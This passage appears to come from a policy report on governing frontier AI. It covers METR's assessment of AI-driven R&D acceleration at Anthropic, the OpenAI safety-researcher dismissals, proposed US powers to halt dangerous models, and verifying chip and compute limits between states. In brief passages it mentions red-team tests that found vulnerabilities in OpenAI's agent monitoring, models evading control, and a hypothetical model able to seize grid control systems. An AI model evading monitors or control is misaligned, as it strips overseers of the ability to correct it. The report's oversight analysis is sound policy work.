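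The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR's overall estimate of about two also rested on evidence it could not publish, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

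METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

Outsiders would have struggled to detect this acceleration on their own. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in pace, could explain the results from public models alone. That explanation no longer worked once METR added Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so access seems to have changed the minds of people who already followed AI closely.

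The public has to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The key evidence it removed included measures of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the acceleration. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety. It did so partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check might have found nothing wrong, but a company under legal inspection could not have cancelled it.

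The terms have since improved somewhat. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access, and cited the companies' pledge in the White House Accord to work with outside evaluators. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), says the team has six people with nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had started their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, under the older terms. They report that Anthropic had the right to veto its publication but made no redactions.

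Getting this far took about a year. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) relied on drafts and other materials that Anthropic had shared. Anthropic was willing and already knew the evaluator, so a new inspectorate dealing with a reluctant company should expect to take longer.

### The OpenAI dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides give very different accounts.

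OpenAI said its investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company has not disclosed what information the researchers allegedly mishandled.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also reports their warning in the letter that communications about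 the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company needs to control what information leaves it, and well-meaning staff could break a reasonable rule. But the researchers' account is also plausible, and OpenAI has published too little for anyone to rule it out.

Outside access continued after the dispute, at least formally. On October 22, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents. METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities in the system as it stood in July. OpenAI let these critical findings come out after the dismissals, but this is little evidence of how freely its staff will talk to the next evaluator.

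Evaluators depend heavily on such conversations. METR might learn from documents that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising faster, but it also needed researchers to explain how their work had changed. If employees fear losing their jobs for answering a question too fully, an evaluator can learn much less even though it still has its badge and laptop.

Whistleblower laws don't fully solve this. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a substantial danger or a violation of the Act to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR among those protected. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Illinois will also require confidential channels and whistleblower protection, according to Morrison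 Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

A legislature could extend this protection to anything an employee tells an approved evaluator in good faith, and require the evaluator to keep trade secrets confidential. The change takes only a few lines of law, but it has to be in force before the employee speaks to the evaluator. Employees also need time to learn about a reporting channel and to see that the company does not punish those who use it.

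### Records and inspectors

A government can pass a reporting requirement within months, but inspectors also need evidence about earlier systems. METR could find an acceleration only because Anthropic had data going back to March 2024. Even so, METR lists an unusually slow earlier period as one reason its estimate might be too high.

Some of this evidence can be recreated if a company keeps a model's weights, because an examiner can run new tests on the old model years later. But early models may all score near zero on a test hard enough to challenge the latest models, while a test that separates the early models may be too easy for the latest ones. An index covering both periods needs models in between that do reasonably well on both kinds of test. If a company deletes an unreleased model from the middle of the series without recording its results, nobody outside the company can fill the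 gap.

A company can't go back and measure how its staff used to work. One Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Unless the company timed its experiments at the time, it can only guess how much that has changed. Logs of what models did are even harder to replace. OpenAI found the Medicare breach almost two months late, and only because it still had records of the run. If it had deleted them after thirty days, it might never have found the breach.

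Once a log is deleted, the chance of a late fix, as used in the earlier worked example, is close to zero. Keeping logs costs little compared with training a frontier model. A law requiring developers to preserve training records, test results and agent logs for several years should therefore come before any agreement on how inspectors will use them.

Training inspectors takes longer than writing such a law. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR recommended larger, more detailed staff surveys and measures that would show acceleration sooner. By August, Anthropic's private report contained a leading indicator that METR could use in its own calculation. METR's staff knew what to ask for in the autumn partly because they had worked through weaker evidence in the spring. A new inspector could read their reports but would still need practice in noticing when a company's figures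 don't support its conclusion.

Only about 13 to 25 people would be needed to provide two and a half full-time evaluators for each of the five to ten companies that Ball and Ramakrishnan place at the frontier. But METR's team examined mainly one question, and inspectors would also have to cover security, weapons and agents' behavior. The companies also want to hire these people. During the assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague who had no such conflict review that person's work. A government could reduce the problem by paying inspectors more and requiring a waiting period before they join a company, although the waiting period would also make the job less attractive.

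### The costs of letting outsiders look

Some of Anthropic's reasons for secrecy are good. Some details of its safety work could help attackers, and others, such as its use of compute, are commercially valuable. It said it redacted parts of METR's report to avoid accelerating other developers. If it has found a much faster way to improve models, publishing the method could speed up every competitor, including careless ones, and defeat much of the purpose of the inspection.

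Evaluators can also leak secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that holds secrets from several frontier companies would be an obvious target for a state. Evaluators should preferably work on company machines and take out only their conclusions, which is easier for an embedded evaluator than for an auditor who receives copies of documents.

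Competition is a smaller concern. The cost of audits and reports is harder on small companies, but the $500 million revenue threshold exempts them from most of the duties. An evaluator who visits several rivals might also carry ideas between them, even by accident. Strict confidentiality rules and assigning different people to each company would limit this.

Cotra argues that the evidence itself should be public, because researchers cannot develop safety standards from judgments they can't examine. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions in METR's report but accepts them as a condition of getting the report, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

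A law could partly achieve both aims by requiring companies to give the complete report to government experts with security clearance, and letting those experts, rather than the company, decide what the public may read. California already requires officials to consider trade secrets and national security before they pass on incident reports. The government experts could also release redacted evidence once it had lost most of its commercial value. A benchmark score might lose its value in only a year, but a training method could remain useful for much longer to a developer trying to catch up.

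## Legal power to delay or stop a model

An evaluator who finds a dangerous model can warn the government, but the government needs legal power to act on the warning. At present, the developer usually decides whether to proceed. Several US proposals from 2026 would give that decision to an official or a judge, and they differ widely in what the government could stop and how soon.

### Designing a power to stop

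The law first has to define whether officials can stop a company from training a model, using it internally, releasing it, or all of these. The power to stop releases alone does little about automated research, which happens inside the company. The power to stop training lets officials act earliest, but they would have to judge a model that does not exist yet.

The law also needs a trigger, which can be a harm that officials expect, a capability found in testing, or a company's failure to supply evidence. Officials can confirm within hours that a report is missing, but proving that a model is about to kill people could take months, and they might not have proof until after people have died.

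The law must say who can delay or stop a model. A cabinet secretary can act within hours, but might do so for political reasons. A judge is more independent, but needs time and rarely knows much about AI. The law must also say whether the company has to prove that the model is safe or the government has to prove that it is dangerous. US drug law puts the burden of proof on the company, while the 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act put most of it on the EPA, which then ordered few tests.

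Finally, the law has to set how fast an order takes effect, how a company can appeal, and when the order ends. An order that takes effect before any hearing should probably expire soon. But an expiry date favors the company if officials are slow, as the 60-day limit in the 1938 drug law did.

### What governments can do now

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can already ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk, restrict a general-purpose model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

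The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only after it evaluates the model and finds a "serious and substantiated concern". The Act sets no deadline for this. It also excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market, so the Commission probably could not stop the internal use of an unreleased model. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service, but they too apply only to services offered to the public.

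The United States has no federal statute written specifically to authorize delaying or stopping an AI model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the blocking power it proposes as going "beyond what exists in current law". According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June executive order relies on voluntary review before release. California's SB 53 authorizes fines but not shutdowns.

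### The American proposals

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives with four other representatives on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

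The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. To do so, the Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that the model will contribute, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon, acted criminally without human oversight, or evaded control.

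A provisional order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making new findings. The company can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The company can also challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court decides otherwise. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and willful ones can lead to prison.

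LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing in August for a September committee vote and for new language on containing models. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

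The Senate's version is much less settled. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of unsafe models. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. As of September, the negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing over how much power to give the government and who should run the tests.

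Anthropic's June framework, one of three proposals the company has made in six months, suggested that an agency could act on any of four violations: a missing report, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, an evaluator without enough time or access, or a finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already deployed. One option would require the agency to go to court for any of these penalties.

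Anthropic's October draft bill is narrower. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a release. The harm thresholds are close to the FRONTIER Act's, and the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

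In November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined legislation that includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). It would also allow internal training and use, as well as releases, to be blocked wherever the risk to the public is "unacceptable" (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Amodei also wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help to improve future ones.

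California may act first. On November 18 the state published recommendations for an emergency power to shut down dangerous models and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations also include baseline safety standards and mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Legislators would still have to write rules on evidence, duration and appeals.

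| Proposal | What the government could stop | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Development, internal use, release | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce, with later court review |
| Senate draft | Release | Model judged unsafe | Government, with a right to go to court |
| Anthropic, June | Deployment | Missing or poor assessment, or significant catastrophic risk | An agency, perhaps only through a court |
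| Anthropic, October | Release | Risk above the harm thresholds | Federal judge |
| Amodei, November | Internal training and use, release | Unacceptable risk | Government, through a defined process |
| California, November | Dangerous models; recursive self-improvement | Emergency, for a shutdown | The state |

A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). It would also allow restrictions short of a shutdown (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Senator Bernie Sanders's September bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level AI department (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

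### A dangerous model inside a company

Suppose a large developer finishes training a model and starts using it internally on day 0. That day, staff find that the model can take over a simulated power grid's control systems without help. The company tells the government at once. It wants to use the model to build a successor, and plans to release it on day 60. If each proposal were already law and fully staffed, the government's options would be roughly these:

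| Proposal | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Suspend internal use, if the risk is imminent | Provisional order in force, hearing under way | Final order in force, if the Secretary issued it in time |
| Senate draft | Prepare to block the release | Block the release | Release blocked unless a court disagrees; internal use continues |
| Anthropic, June | Ask for the company's assessment and an outside evaluation | Seek a ban on deployment if either finds significant risk | Ban in force if the agency has won any court case it needs |
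| Anthropic, October | Wait for an evaluator's report, due 72 hours after the assessment ends | Ask a judge to stop the release | Release blocked if the judge agreed |
| Amodei, November | Bar the model from work on its successor; begin a process to stop other uses | Waiting period continues | Waiting period over, unless an agency has extended it |
| California, November | Order a shutdown, if this counts as an emergency | Keep the order or cap work on the successor, as the statute allows | The same |

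The June framework does not make clear whether its remedies cover internal use. They concern "deployment", a word that Anthropic applies elsewhere in the document to use inside the company. Congress should settle this in the definitions, because the agency's ability to do anything about the successor before day 60 depends on it.

If the Secretary serves a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act on day 0, the company has until day 10 to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to rule. If the company asks on day 10, the ruling is due on day 40, five days before the provisional order expires. A final order issued on day 45 would last until day 135.

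### What a waiting period would buy

A wait of 60 to 90 days gives examiners time to study a model before it starts work on its successor. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about ten weeks, so a similar study would fit into 90 days but not 60. The wait starts automatically, so nobody has to prove a danger first. But it helps only with abilities that examiners find before it ends. If the grid attack had first appeared in month four, the model could already have spent weeks working on its successor.

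The wait would slow AI progress less than its length might suggest. In Lifland's model, a wait that begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Researchers could keep using the previous AI model during the wait, so their AI help would be only a few months out of date. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company that improved its models in small steps might lose even less time.

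These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but two months is a twelfth of the two-year lead time assumed earlier for an inspectorate. The waiting period could protect an existing inspectorate, but it would not give a government time to create one.

Anthropic is trying a shorter, self-imposed delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, while the six-week pretraining delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Research continues during the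 pretraining delay. The six weeks may still be worthwhile for the security work.

Lifland would prefer a longer wait and a cap on the compute that companies can use for AI research. Officials can measure compute, whereas they would have to argue over whether a risk is unacceptable. Lifland would also pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

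### Deadlines that favor the developer

OpenAI's June blueprint would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models before release, but the center could not block them. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty before the evaluation was finished. Khan points out that this would weaken the requirement most when the center was busiest.

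Suppose five companies each submit a new model every three months and the center can evaluate one model a month. It would receive 20 models a year and finish 12, so eight would go on sale without a completed evaluation. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. That would help with a temporary backlog, but a center with a permanent backlog would need more staff.

The FRONTIER Act has a less obvious version of this problem. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in force, and only after ruling on any hearing the company has requested. If the provisional order expires on day 45 before that ruling, the Secretary can't issue a final order, and a second provisional order would need materially different facts. The company in the example could then resume work on its successor, although nobody had decided that the model was safe.

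Congress could fix this by extending the provisional order until the Secretary rules, up to a fixed limit, and by letting the company go to court if the ruling is late. Officials also need to have test methods and hearing staff ready before the first emergency. The EPA finished fewer than a tenth of its new-chemical reviews within 90 days, and the Commerce Department would have 45 days to review a dangerous AI model.

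### Proving that danger is imminent

The company in the example has found an ability in a simulation. No attacker has the model, and it has not tried to escape. A Secretary might call the risk impending because the company plans to release the model, but would find it harder to justify stopping internal use on day 1. Stopping a model because it can automate research would be even harder to justify. Faster research could lead to a catastrophe through several later models, so officials would struggle to connect today's model to 50 deaths in a single incident.

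Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed evaluators apply a broader test of whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk after safeguards. But if a model fails, the evaluator must refer it for an emergency order only when the failure also poses an imminent risk. A model could therefore fail the test without meeting the condition for stopping it.

Anthropic's June framework handles this better, because the agency can act when evidence is missing. A company that refused an evaluator enough access would be in violation whether or not its model was dangerous. A sensible law could combine the two approaches by allowing a short hold when a company cannot show that it has assessed and contained a dangerous ability, and requiring stronger proof for a longer one. This would lead to more mistaken holds, but each would do less harm.

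The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce raise the 10^26 compute threshold but not lower it. As developers learn to reach the same ability with less compute, the emergency power would cover fewer of the models it might be needed for.

### Preemption before replacement

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers covering outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. The ban has no delayed start, but the bill gives Commerce 180 days to write minimum standards for safety frameworks and gives companies a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors.

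If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, it would not require companies to have a federal framework until March 1, 2028. But companies could argue from the first day that California could no longer require them to publish one. Illinois's audits, due to begin in January 2028, might never start. Khan warned that OpenAI's blueprint would create a similar gap by overriding state laws before the federal methods were written.

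California's proposed shutdown power might survive, because emergency shutdowns are not among the three areas, but its plan for compulsory independent testing probably would not. The state could then have the authority to stop a model but little right to the information it needs to decide when to do so. Courts might take years to settle which measures survive.

Congress could let each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty takes effect. In June, Anthropic's position was that Congress should override state laws only if a federal regime is at least as strong as Anthropic's framework, and only in the areas that regime covers. Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states can go beyond, and California's governor has asked for the same. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and also supports Amodei's call to keep companies liable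 in court for harm they cause through carelessness. Liability is a useful addition, but lawsuits after a catastrophe cannot undo the damage.

### Abuse of emergency powers

A government that can stop a model within hours could use that power to punish a company that has annoyed it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must consult the department's AI security chief but can ignore the advice. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds, so a company could lose 45 days to an order based on weak evidence. That is slightly longer than Anthropic's own six-week delay, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

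As safeguards, the bill requires the Secretary to tell Congress about each order within three days and to publish final orders, with redactions. It also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so a president could not stretch another emergency law to avoid the hearing.

Anthropic's June framework offers stronger protection. Its options include barring the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, holding models of equal capability to the same standards, and making the agency sue for every remedy. In urgent cases, a temporary measure could take effect before a court ruled and end after a set period unless the court upheld it. This last option seems the best compromise because the government could still act on day 1 and a judge would see the evidence within weeks.

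According to TechSpot, the October draft gives up that speed by requiring a judge to agree first. It also bars every other federal agency from acting. A judge could probably rule in time on a release planned two months ahead, but even a few days could be too long if a model were already attacking outside computers.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had applied the term to Amodei's November plan. Companies that already have lawyers and safety teams can afford tests that a newcomer cannot, and a leading company might welcome a rule that slows the companies behind it. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth that a startup meets just as it reaches the frontier.

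Part of Anthropic's reply to the charge of regulatory capture is that its June framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), its chief executive says the company has supported regulation even when this brought accusations of capture. The proposed powers would also apply to Anthropic's own models, and its opposition to broad preemption exposes it to stricter state laws. These positions suggest that the company isn't seeking only comfortable rules.

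The thresholds mostly address the complaint about small startups, but they do less for a well-funded challenger, which would cross them before it had much revenue. The FRONTIER Act would burden such a challenger less, because it requires continuous outside assessments only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Its emergency orders, however, could reach any developer above the compute threshold.

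A company can also capture a regulator by making the rules too weak. The October draft protects Anthropic from every federal agency except one, and requires that agency to win in court before it can block a release. There are good reasons to limit emergency powers, but Congress should not treat a regulated company's preferred limits as neutral.

Khan sees the greatest danger in how self-improvement is measured. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the federal center would develop its tests of recursive self-improvement with the companies, using figures they supply. Whoever defines the test largely decides which models the government can stop. The three leading developers already define automated research so differently that the same program could cross one company's threshold but not another's. Congress could let companies contribute evidence and expertise while requiring the government to publish its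 methods, have outsiders check them, and make the final choice itself.

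## Tracking chips and verifying agreements between states

A government can stop a model only within its own borders. If the United States made its developers wait and China did not, the United States could lose its lead, and China might still build a dangerous model. China would have the same problem if it held back alone. Neither is likely to accept a limit on AI unless it can check that the other is complying.

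Secret copies of software are very hard to find. Advanced chips are easier to track because they are physical objects, few factories can make them, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them. *The Closing Window* therefore proposes banning training runs above a set amount of compute, moving all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, and letting countries inspect each other. People could still use existing models.

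Peter Barnett, who wrote the plan, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors halting the development of more advanced AI. Governments that reject a halt could still use most of the plan's tools, for example to check that every large model goes through certain tests before release.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm that a country's declared data centers are doing what the country says and that it has no undeclared ones. The steps below serve one or both of these aims.

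### Counting and locating chips

Counting would start at the factory, where an inspector could record each chip's serial number before it ships. A handful of factories produce nearly all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a few suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits, so new chips are much easier to track than those already sold. Tracking new chips is still a lot of work. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to have employees watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. This is expensive, and hard to do for millions of chips.

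The serial numbers would then go into a chip register, which US officials are far from having. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) reports that US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments, but only in ones they already considered risky.

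Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with about as much combined computing power as one or two of the largest AI supercomputers. The figure is very uncertain because it is extrapolated from the schemes that prosecutors and journalists have found. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is another chance to divert it.

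Researchers at CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, compared several ways of checking where a chip is. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that only in-person inspections and "pings", which time a signal to the chip and back, were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Inspections by mail or video, inventory software, satellite positioning and guesses based on the chip's network connections all fell short on security. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. They would still use inspections to follow up suspicious results.

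A ping works because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a trusted server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, could not reply in less than 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so he can't make the chip look nearer than it is.

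The server also needs proof of which chip replied. Otherwise a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shanghai. A secret key stored in the chip can provide this proof by signing each reply. The need for this key is the main reason location features are easier to build into new chips than to add to old ones. A manufacturer can put the key in the hardware, protect it from tampering, and stop the chip from working unless it regularly confirms its location. Changing a chip already in use means persuading its owner to install new software. IAPS's 2024 report *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that a software-only version looked feasible and fairly cheap. Smugglers would not install it, though honest owners might.

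Each year without a location requirement adds another year's production to the chips that nobody can locate. A hidden stock large enough to train a dangerous model today will still be large enough in three years, and better training methods will make it more useful. This holds even though new chips will soon provide most of the world's computing power. If the total doubled every year, chips sold before the requirement began would make up half of it after one year and an eighth after three.

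Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, and that location alone reveals little about who is using a chip or for what. A chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Feasibility is probably the smaller problem, since occasional pings are much less demanding than constant tracking. But the article is right about location, because inspectors verifying a limit on training also have to know what the chips are doing.

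### Checking what the chips are doing

This is more practical when the chips are in a few large data centers, as most AI computing power already is. *The Closing Window* suggests keeping it that way by limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent chips over the internet instead.

Training and inference produce different patterns of data traffic between chips. In training, thousands of chips constantly exchange data so that they all work with the same updated weights. In inference, a small group of chips can answer a user's question without exchanging data with the rest. But a developer could try to disguise training as inference, and reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart because the model produces many answers before the developer updates the model's weights.

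Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could provide separate evidence:

- Security features inside a chip could record what it ran.
- Devices on the network could intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors could measure power use, to check that the declared work accounts for all of the computing that took place. Inspectors would also rerun part of that work on trusted chips.
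- Whistleblower programs could encourage staff to report violations.
- Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
- Intelligence agencies could search for hidden data centers and secret projects.

The three layers that depend on people need no new technology, and all have precedents, but a government could get around them by giving a secret project to a small, loyal staff. The other three are mostly prototypes or ideas. Baker and colleagues, who reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts, think states could probably get around these layers until engineers solve several hard problems. For example, nobody has a dependable test for code written to fool a partial rerun. Countries also need a way to confirm that a chip's supplier has not built in a back door. Network devices and sensors have an advantage here because engineers from both sides could examine them together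 and then attach them to chips that neither side fully trusts.

Several weak layers of verification can form a strong system if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the six has a 30 percent chance of catching a violation. If they are independent, all six will miss it about 12 percent of the time (0.7^6), so the chance of detection is 88 percent. With only the three layers available today, it would be 66 percent. But a small, loyal and well-hidden staff could defeat all three at once. If those three always succeeded or failed together, their combined chance of detection would be only 30 percent, and the chance with all six would be 76 percent.

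Inspectors would also need to visit data centers to check that nobody had moved the chips or tampered with the equipment. Governments may not want rivals inside military sites, but satellite images, electricity supplies and sales records could provide some of the same information. If countries trusted none of the monitoring devices, they could switch off their chips and let inspectors confirm that the power was off. That would be simple to verify, but everyone would lose the AI that ran on those chips.

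| Step | What works today | What is missing or still a prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips at the factory | There are few factories to watch | A count that rival countries can check |
| Register and locate chips | Inspections in person; pings look feasible | A shared register; pings in general use and secure against a state |
| Concentrate chips in known data centers | Most computing power is already in large ones | A rule that keeps it there; a way to recover smuggled chips |
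| Tell training from inference | Declarations, interviews and whistleblowers | Chip records, network devices and sensors that a state cannot fool |
| Inspect | Visits and satellite images | Access to military sites; tests that do not expose secret code |

Baker and colleagues warn that a verification system could also expose confidential information, slow innovation and concentrate power. If a system that monitors chips can also switch them off, whoever controls it could shut down a rival's economy or a company it disliked. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, and monitoring only projects that use thousands of chips for months, which would exempt universities and most businesses.

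### How quickly a compute limit wears out

How long a compute limit lasts depends on how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. *The Closing Window* puts this fall at a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If an ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of *f* each year, it will take 10^26 / *f*^*t* FLOP after *t* years. The requirement therefore falls a hundredfold, to 10^24 FLOP, in ln 100 / ln *f* years, which is about 4.2 years if *f* is 3 and about 1.1 years if *f* is 60.

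Inspectors have to find chips rather than operations, so it helps to convert one into the other. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 can manage in training, and a developer is willing to run it for 100 days. The number of chips needed for the same ability would fall like this:

| Years from now | Chips needed if compute falls 3 times a year | Chips needed if compute falls 60 times a year |
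|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 480 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 8 |
| 3 | 1,100 | Fewer than 1 |
| 4 | 360 | Fewer than 1 |

A site with 29,000 chips needs tens of megawatts of power and is hard to hide, but 360 chips would fit in 45 ordinary AI servers. The chips already smuggled into China, if all were as good as an H100, could carry out about 15 of today's 10^26-FLOP training runs at once, although they are spread among many owners. At the slower rate, the same stock could carry out more than a thousand equivalent runs at once four years from now.

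The faster rate is unlikely to last for several years, and a model has to fit in the chips' memory however little compute its training takes. But even at the slower rate, governments would have to lower the limit every year and look for smaller and smaller sites. Developers might also spread one large training run over many small sites linked by the internet. Governments could respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent developer might evade both.

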